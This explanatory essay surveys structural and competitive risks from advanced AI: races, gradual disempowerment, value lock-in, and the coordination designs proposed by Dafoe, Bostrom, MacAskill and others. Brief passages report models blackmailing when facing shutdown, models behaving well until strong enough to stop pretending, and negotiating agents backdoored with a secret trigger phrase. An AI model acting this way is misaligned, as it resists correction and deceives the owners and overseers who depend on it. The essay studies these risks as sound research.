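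The essay also explains why the distinction affects research priorities. Dafoe contrasted three pictures of advanced AI, as a single system far more intelligent than any person, a large and varied population of systems, or a general-purpose technology like electricity. Someone who expects the single system has reason to focus on the few laboratories that might build it. Under the other two pictures, danger can arise in many more situations, and studying it requires economists, historians and political scientists as well as engineers. Dafoe's example was the combustion engine, which contributed to suburban sprawl, bombing and climate change, though no one person was at fault.

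One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay for a safe car or cot, and that when it doesn't, companies may only be giving people what they want. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 extra, about 2% of its buyers took them. On this view, competition does damage only when it harms someone other than the buyer or seller.

Dafoe replied that he meant the safety that remains after a company has done everything that helps it win. He described competitive pressure as the amount by which a little more effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose a contract is worth 100 million and one more month of overtime would raise a company's chance of getting it from 50% to 60%. The overtime is worth 10 million, so the company will sacrifice anything it values at less than that. If the company were far ahead and the overtime raised its chance only from 95% to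 96%, it would sacrifice only things it values at less than 1 million. Pressure is therefore greatest between close rivals. Each company's gain is its rival's loss, so both put in more effort than they would if they could agree to hold back, even if no customer or bystander suffers.

### Has past competition been kind to people?

A broader objection is that people have competed for thousands of years and most now live better than their ancestors. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) replied that the invention of farming did not obviously improve people's lives. He argued that people gained after the Industrial Revolution because machines made their work more valuable. Factories needed workers, later industries needed educated ones, and countries increasingly needed their citizens' support to be powerful. If AI replaces human labour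 more than it assists it, and governments no longer need their citizens' support, the same competition could make people worse off.

This reply explains why the past might be a poor guide, but it is weaker as a forecast. Dafoe wrote only that the gains "may be attributable" to the value of human labour. Unions, elections and scientific medicine also improved lives, though easily replaced workers would have found it harder to win unions and elections. The argument also depends on AI mostly replacing people, which was uncertain when he wrote.

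Dafoe compared such warnings with those of military analysts in the 1920s, who expected unstoppable bombers to drop poison gas on cities. The analysts were wrong about the date and the weapon, but he thinks they understood the logic of nuclear war before nuclear weapons existed. The comparison weakens his case, because a warning that still counts as correct after getting both the date and the weapon wrong is difficult to disprove.

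He also gave a recent example of someone using competition to argue against something people value. In notes for an appearance before Congress, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, planned to respond to any proposal to break up the company by arguing that this would strengthen Chinese companies. If politicians accept such arguments, rivalry between countries can weaken competition within them. But a monopolist would make this argument even if it were false.

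### What forces people through the door

Dafoe's interest in these questions began before his work on AI. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he described his thesis from the early 2010s on whether people control technological change. By the time of the interview, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the AI race.

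Historians of technology sometimes say that a new invention opens a door without making anyone go through it. Dafoe argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." A small group can live as it likes for a while, but its way of life needs resources to spread or even survive, and the group eventually meets neighbours who have adopted more effective tools. Most of the pressure comes from anticipation, as societies try to find their weaknesses before a war exposes them, so even rare wars can shape a society.

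Dafoe's main case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for about two centuries Japan sought little contact with the outside world. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. When the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships back the following year, he said he would bring more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

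The case shows that a society can refuse a technology for a long time, but perhaps only as long as stronger countries leave it alone. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that being an island helped Japan, since a country on the Asian steppe could not have held out for two hundred years. Dafoe chose Japan because it was an unusually clear case. In most cases people also copy rich and powerful neighbours out of admiration, so it is hard to tell how much of the change competition forced. He also agreed that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, which should leave countries more room to choose.

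### Research programmes beyond the single system

Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger published a long research agenda in 2020, the year before Critch's Production Web stories. They wrote in the preface that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed at length the risk of AI destroying humanity. One reason, they suggested, was that the problem involves so many people, present and future, that it is hard for any one researcher to take on as a goal. Another was that computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their inventions might do.

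Researchers sorted the problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. Suppose a farmer asks one AI system to water her fields. It has to understand her and do what she wants, which is the usual alignment problem. If several systems share the work, they also have to avoid undoing one another's decisions. If a whole village shares one system, somebody has to decide whose fields come first. And if a hundred farms along a river each have their own aligned system, every field may get the water its owner asked for until the river runs dry. Aligning each system with its owner fully solves only the first of these problems.

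Critch later cited Dafoe's work in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he described structural risk as a fairly agent-agnostic idea, meaning that it doesn't depend much on who does what. He added that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid little attention to what keeps such processes going. He proposed that a control loop does this, much as a thermostat turns the heating back on whenever a room cools. In the Production Web, the loop is the competitive pressure to automate. He thought that finding such loops could help people predict where a process will end without knowing each step, though he also noted that races towards higher safety standards have happened.

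In 2020, Dafoe and several colleagues proposed a related programme, cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "alignment is insufficient for good outcomes", since great powers with perfectly obedient AI could still fight. He went further, saying that completely solving alignment might not even be necessary. If people knew the scale up to which they could trust their systems, and the whole world could coordinate, everyone could agree to stop there. But people could not learn that limit by observing a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

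Even simple programs can cause trouble through the way they interact. Dafoe mentioned online booksellers whose software sets prices based on each other's prices. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 30% more than the first, each round raises the price by about 29%. After forty rounds, a $50 book will cost more than a million dollars, a result neither seller wants even though both programs followed their rules correctly.

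AI might also make agreements easier. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 300,000 for a house and the seller would accept 280,000. Both bluff, because revealing their limit would weaken their position, and the sale may fall through. Dafoe suggested that each could tell their limit to an AI delegate and put the two delegates in a sealed box, which could release only a price or the news that there was no deal. Wiblin asked why companies wouldn't develop agents' deal-making skills anyway, since customers will want them. Dafoe thought they would to some extent, but argued for starting early, just as engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car.

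These programmes grew while researchers disagreed about which disaster to expect. In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The researchers estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. These scenarios included takeover by a single superintelligent system, both parts of *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse. The answers varied widely, respondents had little confidence in them, and no scenario was a clear favourite. Competition among loyal systems was not listed separately, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers worried about it.

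### Institutions that no longer need people

Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known recent account of structural risk from AI, with Kulveit, Douglas and three others. The paper's argument resembles Dafoe's reply about the Industrial Revolution but covers more of society. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not work without people. People can deliberately control institutions by voting, complaining and shopping elsewhere. That control has always had less visible support as well, because an institution that treats people too badly loses the workers, audience or soldiers it depends on.

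In the economy, this dependence takes the form of wages, which would no longer go mainly to people if AI did their jobs. A company has to offer good nurses a tolerable life to employ them, but it would not have to do so if it used AI nurses instead.

People have been both the makers and the audience of culture, so a song that nobody enjoys disappears, and a belief that quickly kills its followers has trouble spreading. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to produce, choose and pass on a growing share of what people read and hear. Ideas could then spread because they suit machines, or because they hold lonely people's attention, even if they make those people's lives worse. Culture could also change too fast for people to notice which ideas were hurting them.

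States have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, because their relatives may be in it. Automated police would remove that worry, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Political scientists have long debated whether oil money also makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, by letting them pay their armies without asking much of the population. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. If the comparison holds, much will depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the AI money arrives.

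Kulveit and colleagues think damage to one of these institutions would spread to the others, so people could not count on using one to repair another, as voters have used the state to tax rich companies. Companies that no longer need workers could lobby to weaken the laws that protect voters, and media produced by AI could persuade voters that nothing was wrong. This is the hardest part of their argument to test, because similar pressures have long existed and have sometimes provoked successful resistance.

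### Would loyal AI systems raise the alarm?

The main objection to this account, which Christiano and Shulman made to Critch, is that AI systems that really served people would warn them in time.

A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it alone. If a loyal assistant told a nurse that hospitals would stop hiring nurses in eight years, she could retrain or buy shares, but she could not make hospitals need nurses by herself. She would have to vote or join with other nurses while that still had some effect, and her assistant could help her with both. The objection is therefore strongest early on, when people still have bargaining power and the warning is most likely to sound exaggerated.

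The argument that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders also works less well here than against the Production Web, where the companies eventually kill everyone, including presidents and shareholders. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a president could stay in power without needing voters. If a truthful adviser told her that citizens were losing influence over her government, she might be pleased. Whether machines or only a few powerful people end up in control then depends on whether the advisers stay loyal to those people.

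Even leaders who would suffer from a disaster may knowingly risk it. Dafoe described a standard model in which two rivals keep raising the stakes until one gives way. On simple assumptions, each pays on average a third of the value it places on the prize. If losing the AI race seemed as bad as a nuclear war, he wrote, a leader might rationally accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Because a third is an average, some sides would pay a larger share. In one simple version, each side's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both sides pay what they bid. A side that values the prize at 100 then bids 50.

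Real races could be more dangerous than the one in the model, because leaders may be overconfident, believe their own side is more careful, or see backing down as a humiliation. Good advisers could correct the first two mistakes, but they wouldn't reduce the risk in the model, where the rivals already calculate correctly. Only an agreement or a smaller prize would reduce that risk.

A stronger version of the objection is that advanced AI systems would be so good at making agreements that they could solve these problems for us. Dafoe calls this the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. He told 80,000 Hours that it needs careful testing because, if it is true, people can concentrate on safety and alignment and leave coordination to AI systems. One reason to believe it is that AI systems can exchange far more words than human diplomats. Another is that one side could test a copy of the other's negotiator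 many times to see whether it keeps its promises.

Dafoe also gave reasons for doubt. People can often read one another because they share a body, a history and a fairly narrow range of goals. An AI system might want something unfamiliar, or be willing to stake everything on a coin toss that most people would refuse. Its owner has little reason to let a rival inspect its internal workings during a negotiation. Someone could also train it to behave well until it meets a secret phrase, in which case the test copy would behave perfectly but the real negotiator might not. Present methods have great difficulty detecting such training.

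Another objection is that institutions sometimes look after people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly neither work nor fight. Self-interest explains part of this, since pensioners vote and most younger people expect to grow old. Still, the spending shows that legal rights can last for decades after someone's economic usefulness ends. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count partly because working people would defend the elections, and that there has never been a society in which almost nobody was needed to work or fight.

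Dafoe thought that gradual value erosion might be easier to notice and manage than a sudden disaster, but that people might pay too little attention to it until it was hard to reverse.

### One word for several mechanisms

Researchers now use "structural" for mechanisms that have little in common. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) applies it to what language models learn from human writing. In some tests, models facing shutdown have resorted to blackmail. Sornette and colleagues argue that human records are full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts that one side could not refuse, so a model that has learned from them will reproduce coercion when it holds a strong position over someone. They don't see the blackmail as evidence of malice or a mind of the model's own. They conclude that governance must address how AI magnifies human conflicts, because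 changing the intentions of individual models will not be enough.

Sornette and colleagues have offered a possible cause of misalignment that doesn't require companies to compete, since a monopolist's model would learn from the same books. A model that blackmails its owner is also plainly failing to do what its owner wants, wherever it learned the method. This cause calls for a different remedy than a price war or an arms race does.

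The table applies the questions about rivals and faithful agents to six mechanisms. Like the diagnostic test, the answers assume that faithful systems also make no honest mistakes.

| Mechanism | Example | Does it need rivals? | What if every AI system did what its principal wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technology makes waiting dangerous | AI that can find a rival's missile submarines | Yes | The risk remains |
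| Competitors give up what doesn't help them win | The furniture makers' daylight and August holidays | Yes | The loss remains unless the owners strike a bargain |
| Competitors use systems that aren't ready | Uber's disabled brake | Usually | The risk mostly disappears, since nobody needs to disable a brake that never misfires |
| Small harms to outsiders add up | Exhaust fumes and climate change | No | The harm remains |
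| Institutions stop needing people | A state that lives on taxes from AI companies | No | The problem remains, but people get better warnings |
| Models learn coercion from human records | A model that blackmails its owner | No | The harm disappears |

Only in the furniture makers' case is the loss of values clearly driven by selection. The others involve fear, haste, harm to strangers, lost bargaining power or bad lessons. *What we're missing*, an essay on structural risks, claims that advanced AI will bring upheaval whether or not people design it safely and use it responsibly. That claim is therefore plausible for some of these mechanisms and wrong for others.

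Structural risk is a useful category because it reminds people to look beyond whoever or whatever is most directly to blame, but its boundaries are unclear. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, concedes that the boundaries will be vague if the term covers only risks with especially important structural causes. Most disasters involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives, and the Uber crash involved at least the last two.

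The word "structural" also affects whom people blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. A company that skips a safety test because its rivals do is under real pressure, but calling the risk structural should not excuse it, especially if it also lobbied against a rule that would have made every company run the test.

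The distinction matters most for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the process it describes could happen without competition, though many readers will take the paper to be about competition. Competition would speed up the process, but a single world government with automated police and a large income from AI would need its citizens just as little, and they would have no other country to escape to.

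## Can value loss through competition be stopped without locking values in?

A single world government is also close to the remedy Bostrom proposed in 2004. He feared futures in which competition leads uploaded minds to lose their consciousness or their leisure. He argued that if competition leads there by default, people can avoid it only by controlling their own evolution, which only a singleton could do. He also argued that winning such a contest doesn't mean the winners deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but the result would still be a disaster.

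People could try to prevent dangerous agents from arising, or they could change society so that those agents no longer outgrow everyone else. Bostrom thought prevention would fail.

### Why prevention fails

Random copying errors are easy to prevent, since engineers could encrypt self-copying machines so that almost any accidental change would break them. But agents also change by learning, adding abilities and combining modules from different minds. An upload who doubles her memory and rents a better planning module might stop valuing music, and nobody could have predicted this from the parts. Bostrom thought ruling out such surprises might require a static society that banned personal experiments and enhancement, which he found undesirable in itself.

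Prevention would also start too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves many times if they could, and would happily give up leisure to do it. Their copies would take over even if no new kind of agent appeared. Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. He kept prevention as a supplement for clear dangers, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

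### What a market leaves unprotected

Eudaemonic agents, the conscious agents who enjoy things for their own sake, might buy the lives they want. Similarly, governments don't tax investment to make people take holidays, because anyone who values a holiday can pay for one. Bostrom doubted that buying power would be enough to protect eudaemonic agents. Agents who care only about growth might rob them or lobby for laws that take their wealth. Theft can go in both directions, but he expected the more productive side to gain on balance.

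Property rights would not stop tastes from drifting either. Bostrom suggested that an upload could copy herself before altering her mind and give the copy the power to undo any changes it disapproves of. That would help people who are afraid of changing, but not a society in which many people don't mind changing.

The last problem is that a future with eudaemonic agents is a public good, so people can enjoy it without paying for it. Suppose a million people would each pay up to 50 to ensure that someone still enjoys music in the distant future, and a conservation fund could ensure it for 10 each. One person's contribution of 10 buys a millionth of the result, which is worth 0.00005 to her. So she keeps her money, everyone else does the same, and each ends up 40 worse off than if all had paid.

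### Taxing what wins

A government could ban uploads from renting modules to do their thinking, but Bostrom preferred to tax the practice and subsidize minds that think for themselves, so that outsourcing would continue where it was most useful. He also did not want to eliminate every agent without feelings, because robots that own property but have no feelings could increase the eudaemonic agents' total wealth even while reducing their share of the world's wealth.

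A simple calculation gives an idea of how heavy the tax would have to be. Suppose the wealth of eudaemonic agents grows by 4% a year and everybody else's by 5%. The government taxes the faster growers' wealth at a yearly rate τ and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who own a share x of all wealth. Both groups then grow equally fast if

5% − τ = 4% + τ(1 − x)/x

which simplifies to τ = x × 1%. Keeping half the world's wealth in eudaemonic hands takes a tax of 0.5% a year, and everyone's wealth then grows by 4.5%. Keeping a tenth takes a tax of only 0.1%, with growth of 4.9%. The tax rises with the handicap, so it would be five times as heavy if enjoying life cost five percentage points of growth. The government would also have to know whom to subsidize. An upload who loves music is hard to distinguish from one who hums for the money.

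### Why one country could not do it alone

Suppose one country adopts the tax to keep half its wealth owned by eudaemonic agents, while its neighbour lets the fast growers take over. The first economy grows by 4.5% a year and the second by nearly 5%, so the first halves in size relative to the second about every 140 years. In an upload economy that doubled every month, a policy that cut the growth rate by a tenth would halve the country's relative size every ten months.

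Bostrom concluded that selection would reappear among countries. Governments might foresee this and abandon the policy early, so the damage could come long before any country fell behind. A singleton would have no rivals. It could allow experiments because it could step in if one went badly. To keep control of distant colonies, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey a few laws and to pass that desire on, and it could delay settling space until it knew how to do this reliably.

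Bostrom also considered what would happen if nobody built a singleton and the competitors went to war. He thought alliances would probably include both beings who enjoy life and beings who don't. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance if others could scan their motives and check the commitment. A colony of musicians who were also good engineers might then negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe forever.

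He called this a detour. The war would waste resources and might kill everyone, and the permanent alliance at the end would itself be a kind of singleton, so people would do better to build one directly. The detour is also a poor plan for the musicians, since it works only if they have something to offer and choose the winning side.

### How a government could become permanent

Bostrom's paper ends by warning that a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. So far no regime has been permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists reasons why states have fallen: foreigners invaded them, their rulers died, new technology changed what people valued, or their own supporters rebelled. A world government would have no foreign states to invade it. If AGI systems ran it and were reliably aligned with its constitution, its officials would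 not die or rebel.

The founders of a government could spend years discussing their constitution with an AI system and then store copies of the system in many places. Later generations could ask it what the founders might have thought of a new technology, whereas they can't consult the people who wrote the Bible. Comparing the copies would make accidental damage easy to correct. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of holding the wrong digit at some position, a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%.

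Drift in an AI's values is harder to prevent, because the AI has to keep learning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, and briefing several copies differently and letting them argue. If the copies kept disagreeing about a question, a cautious enough government could stop its AI systems from ever considering it, even if that meant halting philosophy.

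They are fairly sure that information could survive and less sure that drift could be eliminated. They think it would be feasible for such an institution to last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and it didn't meet aliens. Ending death would not be enough to make a regime last that long. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

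The philosopher William MacAskill takes the argument further in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also be able to design citizens who approve of them, and would then not need spies.

A ruler need not achieve all this at once. Someone who can hold power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the following forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last, and the chance of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period. The chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the chance of surviving even ten periods would be only 35%. Holding power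 indefinitely therefore depends heavily on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk.

MacAskill expects that some people will try to lock in their values, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and longer lives would give them more reason to. People with sincere ideals may be tempted too, since leaving the future open risks letting fascists eventually win. He estimates that the range of possible values for the future will narrow by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

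Lock-in can happen even if nobody tries to control anything. Finnveden and colleagues define it as an event, intended or not, after which far fewer outcomes remain likely. One of their examples is independent groups settling space in different directions until nobody can ever coordinate them again.

### What Hanson and Carlsmith fear

Hanson distrusts governments large enough to choose humanity's values. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that many systems decay with time and suggests that global governance might make the whole world decay together. He has also written there that a world government would probably promise more than it could deliver, and that with no outside threats it could preserve itself even if it did harm.

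Robin Hanson had proposed that a large government adopt futarchy, his scheme in which voters choose a goal and betting markets determine the policies most likely to achieve it. A shared long-term goal might then keep civilization from collapsing. He already feared that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or forbid anyone to settle the universe. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he admitted that he had overlooked the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

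These dangers call for different safeguards. A government that decays may eventually break up and let competition back in, while good management would make a government with bad values worse. Even well-meaning rulers could lock in their mistakes. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal.

MacAskill shares some of this concern. He wonders whether moral progress depends on new generations growing up without their parents' views. If it does, parents who could choose their children's values might end it. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses, and thought superintelligence would be safer under a coalition of democracies than under any single power.

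In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith compared top-down control of future competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He thinks people tend to compare unrestrained competition with their favourite kind of control, when an attempt at control might produce tyranny, stagnation or the inefficiency of a guild that keeps newcomers out. He is also unsure that control would work, because selection happens at every level, including among the officials meant to restrain it.

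Whether control is worth attempting depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose unrestrained competition leads to a future worth 20 on a scale where the best is worth 100, while control leads to a future worth 80 if it goes well and −40 if it becomes tyranny. Control is then worth attempting only if it has more than a 50% chance of going well. If competition would instead lead to a future worth 0, any chance above one in three is enough.

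Carlsmith thinks that even the locusts' world might be worth something, since consciousness might come with any intelligent mind that can model itself, and that their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. He is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak. But he thinks a terrible result is plausible enough that he rejects simply letting competition run, and he thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint despite the risks.

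### Will anyone be able to coordinate?

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written for GovAI, examines whether humanity could restrain competition at all. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks a world government or strong coordination among several powers might prevent this. Without either, defence would have to be so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

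He does not estimate how likely a world government is. Political units have grown from small bands to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled everyone. One country might conquer the rest if it grew much faster. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to around 95%. A new ideology might also unite people. Someone in the year 600 wondering whether the Persians or the Byzantines would come to rule the whole Middle East would not have thought of Islam.

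People can also coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots and could watch the others. Countries worked together to limit the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But in more dangerous disputes, governments may be unable to trust each other's promises. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but nothing would then stop the stronger country from using its new land to demand more.

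Assadi discusses treaties backed by large deposits that a party would lose by cheating, and robots that both sides build together to enforce an agreement. A 2015 programming contest illustrates the difficulty of building an enforcer together. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would look honest to experts but let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Two governments building an enforcer together would each have to worry about similar tricks, and an AI system is harder to inspect than a short program.

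Assadi gives a formula for the minimum chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

He doesn't assign values to the probabilities, but if each is 50%, the minimum is 12.5%. He argues that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. Dismissing it takes less confidence than that suggests, because someone who gives each safeguard a little under an 80% chance of appearing when the earlier ones fail gets a minimum below 1%. However, the mistrust that prevents a world government would probably also prevent strong coordination, so the chances given to later safeguards should not be too high. The formula also gives only a minimum, since a world government could still let competition continue.

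Assadi does not claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he worries that attempts to prevent it could be useless or harmful. He quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could last by stagnating, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. If so, internal decay would not necessarily bring such a state down. Assadi thinks encouraging coordination among countries may be more promising than promoting a world government.

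### Three narrower designs

People could restrain competition without giving one power control over everything. But competitors like Carlsmith's locusts will not agree to stop, so every design needs some way to prevent them or restrain them by force.

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves | What it locks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreements | Arms races and waste that every signatory dislikes | Faster growth by people who give up more | A short list of bans and the power to enforce them |
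| Secure property, with freedom inside each share | Conquest and theft, and races for resources that already have an owner | Drift and cruelty inside a share | The first division of resources |
| Limits that people can revise | Whatever the current rules forbid | Whatever voters decide to allow | The procedure for changing the rules, and who has a vote |

A narrow agreement might ban burning galaxies for speed, or weapons that could kill everyone. MacAskill thinks two countries could have AI systems enforce such a treaty indefinitely, if each could verify that the other's military and police machines would obey it. The treaty would not help the furniture makers unless it also protected their holidays. It would lock in little at first, though he warns that even minimal moral rules might lead step by step to much more lock-in. Locusts wouldn't sign, so the signatories would need enough power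 and warning to stop them, and the treaty would have to apply to people who never agreed to it.

Secure property would instead deal with locusts by limiting them to a share of the resources. If stars are easy to defend, a locust could burn only its own and would then run out. Other owners could spend their resources on whatever they liked without falling behind in an arms race. But if attack is easier than defence, somebody has to guard the borders, and the guard needs to be stronger than any owner. A rule against interfering in another's share would also protect cruel owners, so Wei Dai's worry about groups that build terrible utopias applies here too.

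This design locks in the first division, so the method of division matters a great deal. Suppose there are 100 billion star systems in the galaxy. An equal division among eight billion people would give each of them about a dozen. An auction would give a country with 30% of the world's money around 30 billion, and a country with 0.1% about 100 million. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, the first to launch might get nearly everything. Owners could trade or give stars away afterwards, but as MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. The division also has to happen before the race starts, because secure property rights don't slow a race for stars that nobody owns yet.

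Limits that people can revise come closest to meeting Hanson's objection, because they don't require anyone to know today which values are right. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could restrain locusts for as long as voters wanted it to. But it might need much of the same machinery as a permanent dictatorship, and somebody could seize that machinery.

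Competition can also change the electorate. Suppose a law limits how often uploads may copy themselves, and voters suspend it for a year as an experiment. One per cent of citizens want to copy themselves without limit, and their numbers double every month while everyone else's stay the same. After seven months they are a majority, and by the end of the year they are about 98% of the population and will not vote to restore the limit. A constitution could guard against this by making limits easy to tighten and slow to loosen, or by giving each family of copies a single vote, but it would have to protect those rules from revision.

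Settling space raises the same problem. A government can lift a ban on launches in any year but cannot call back a probe that travels at nearly the speed of light, so waiting would keep more options open. But MacAskill estimates that the Sun emits enough energy in minutes or hours to send a small craft to every star system in the galaxy and to the galaxies beyond. A single craft would need a tiny fraction of that energy, so a government that wanted everyone to wait would have to watch anyone who could build one.
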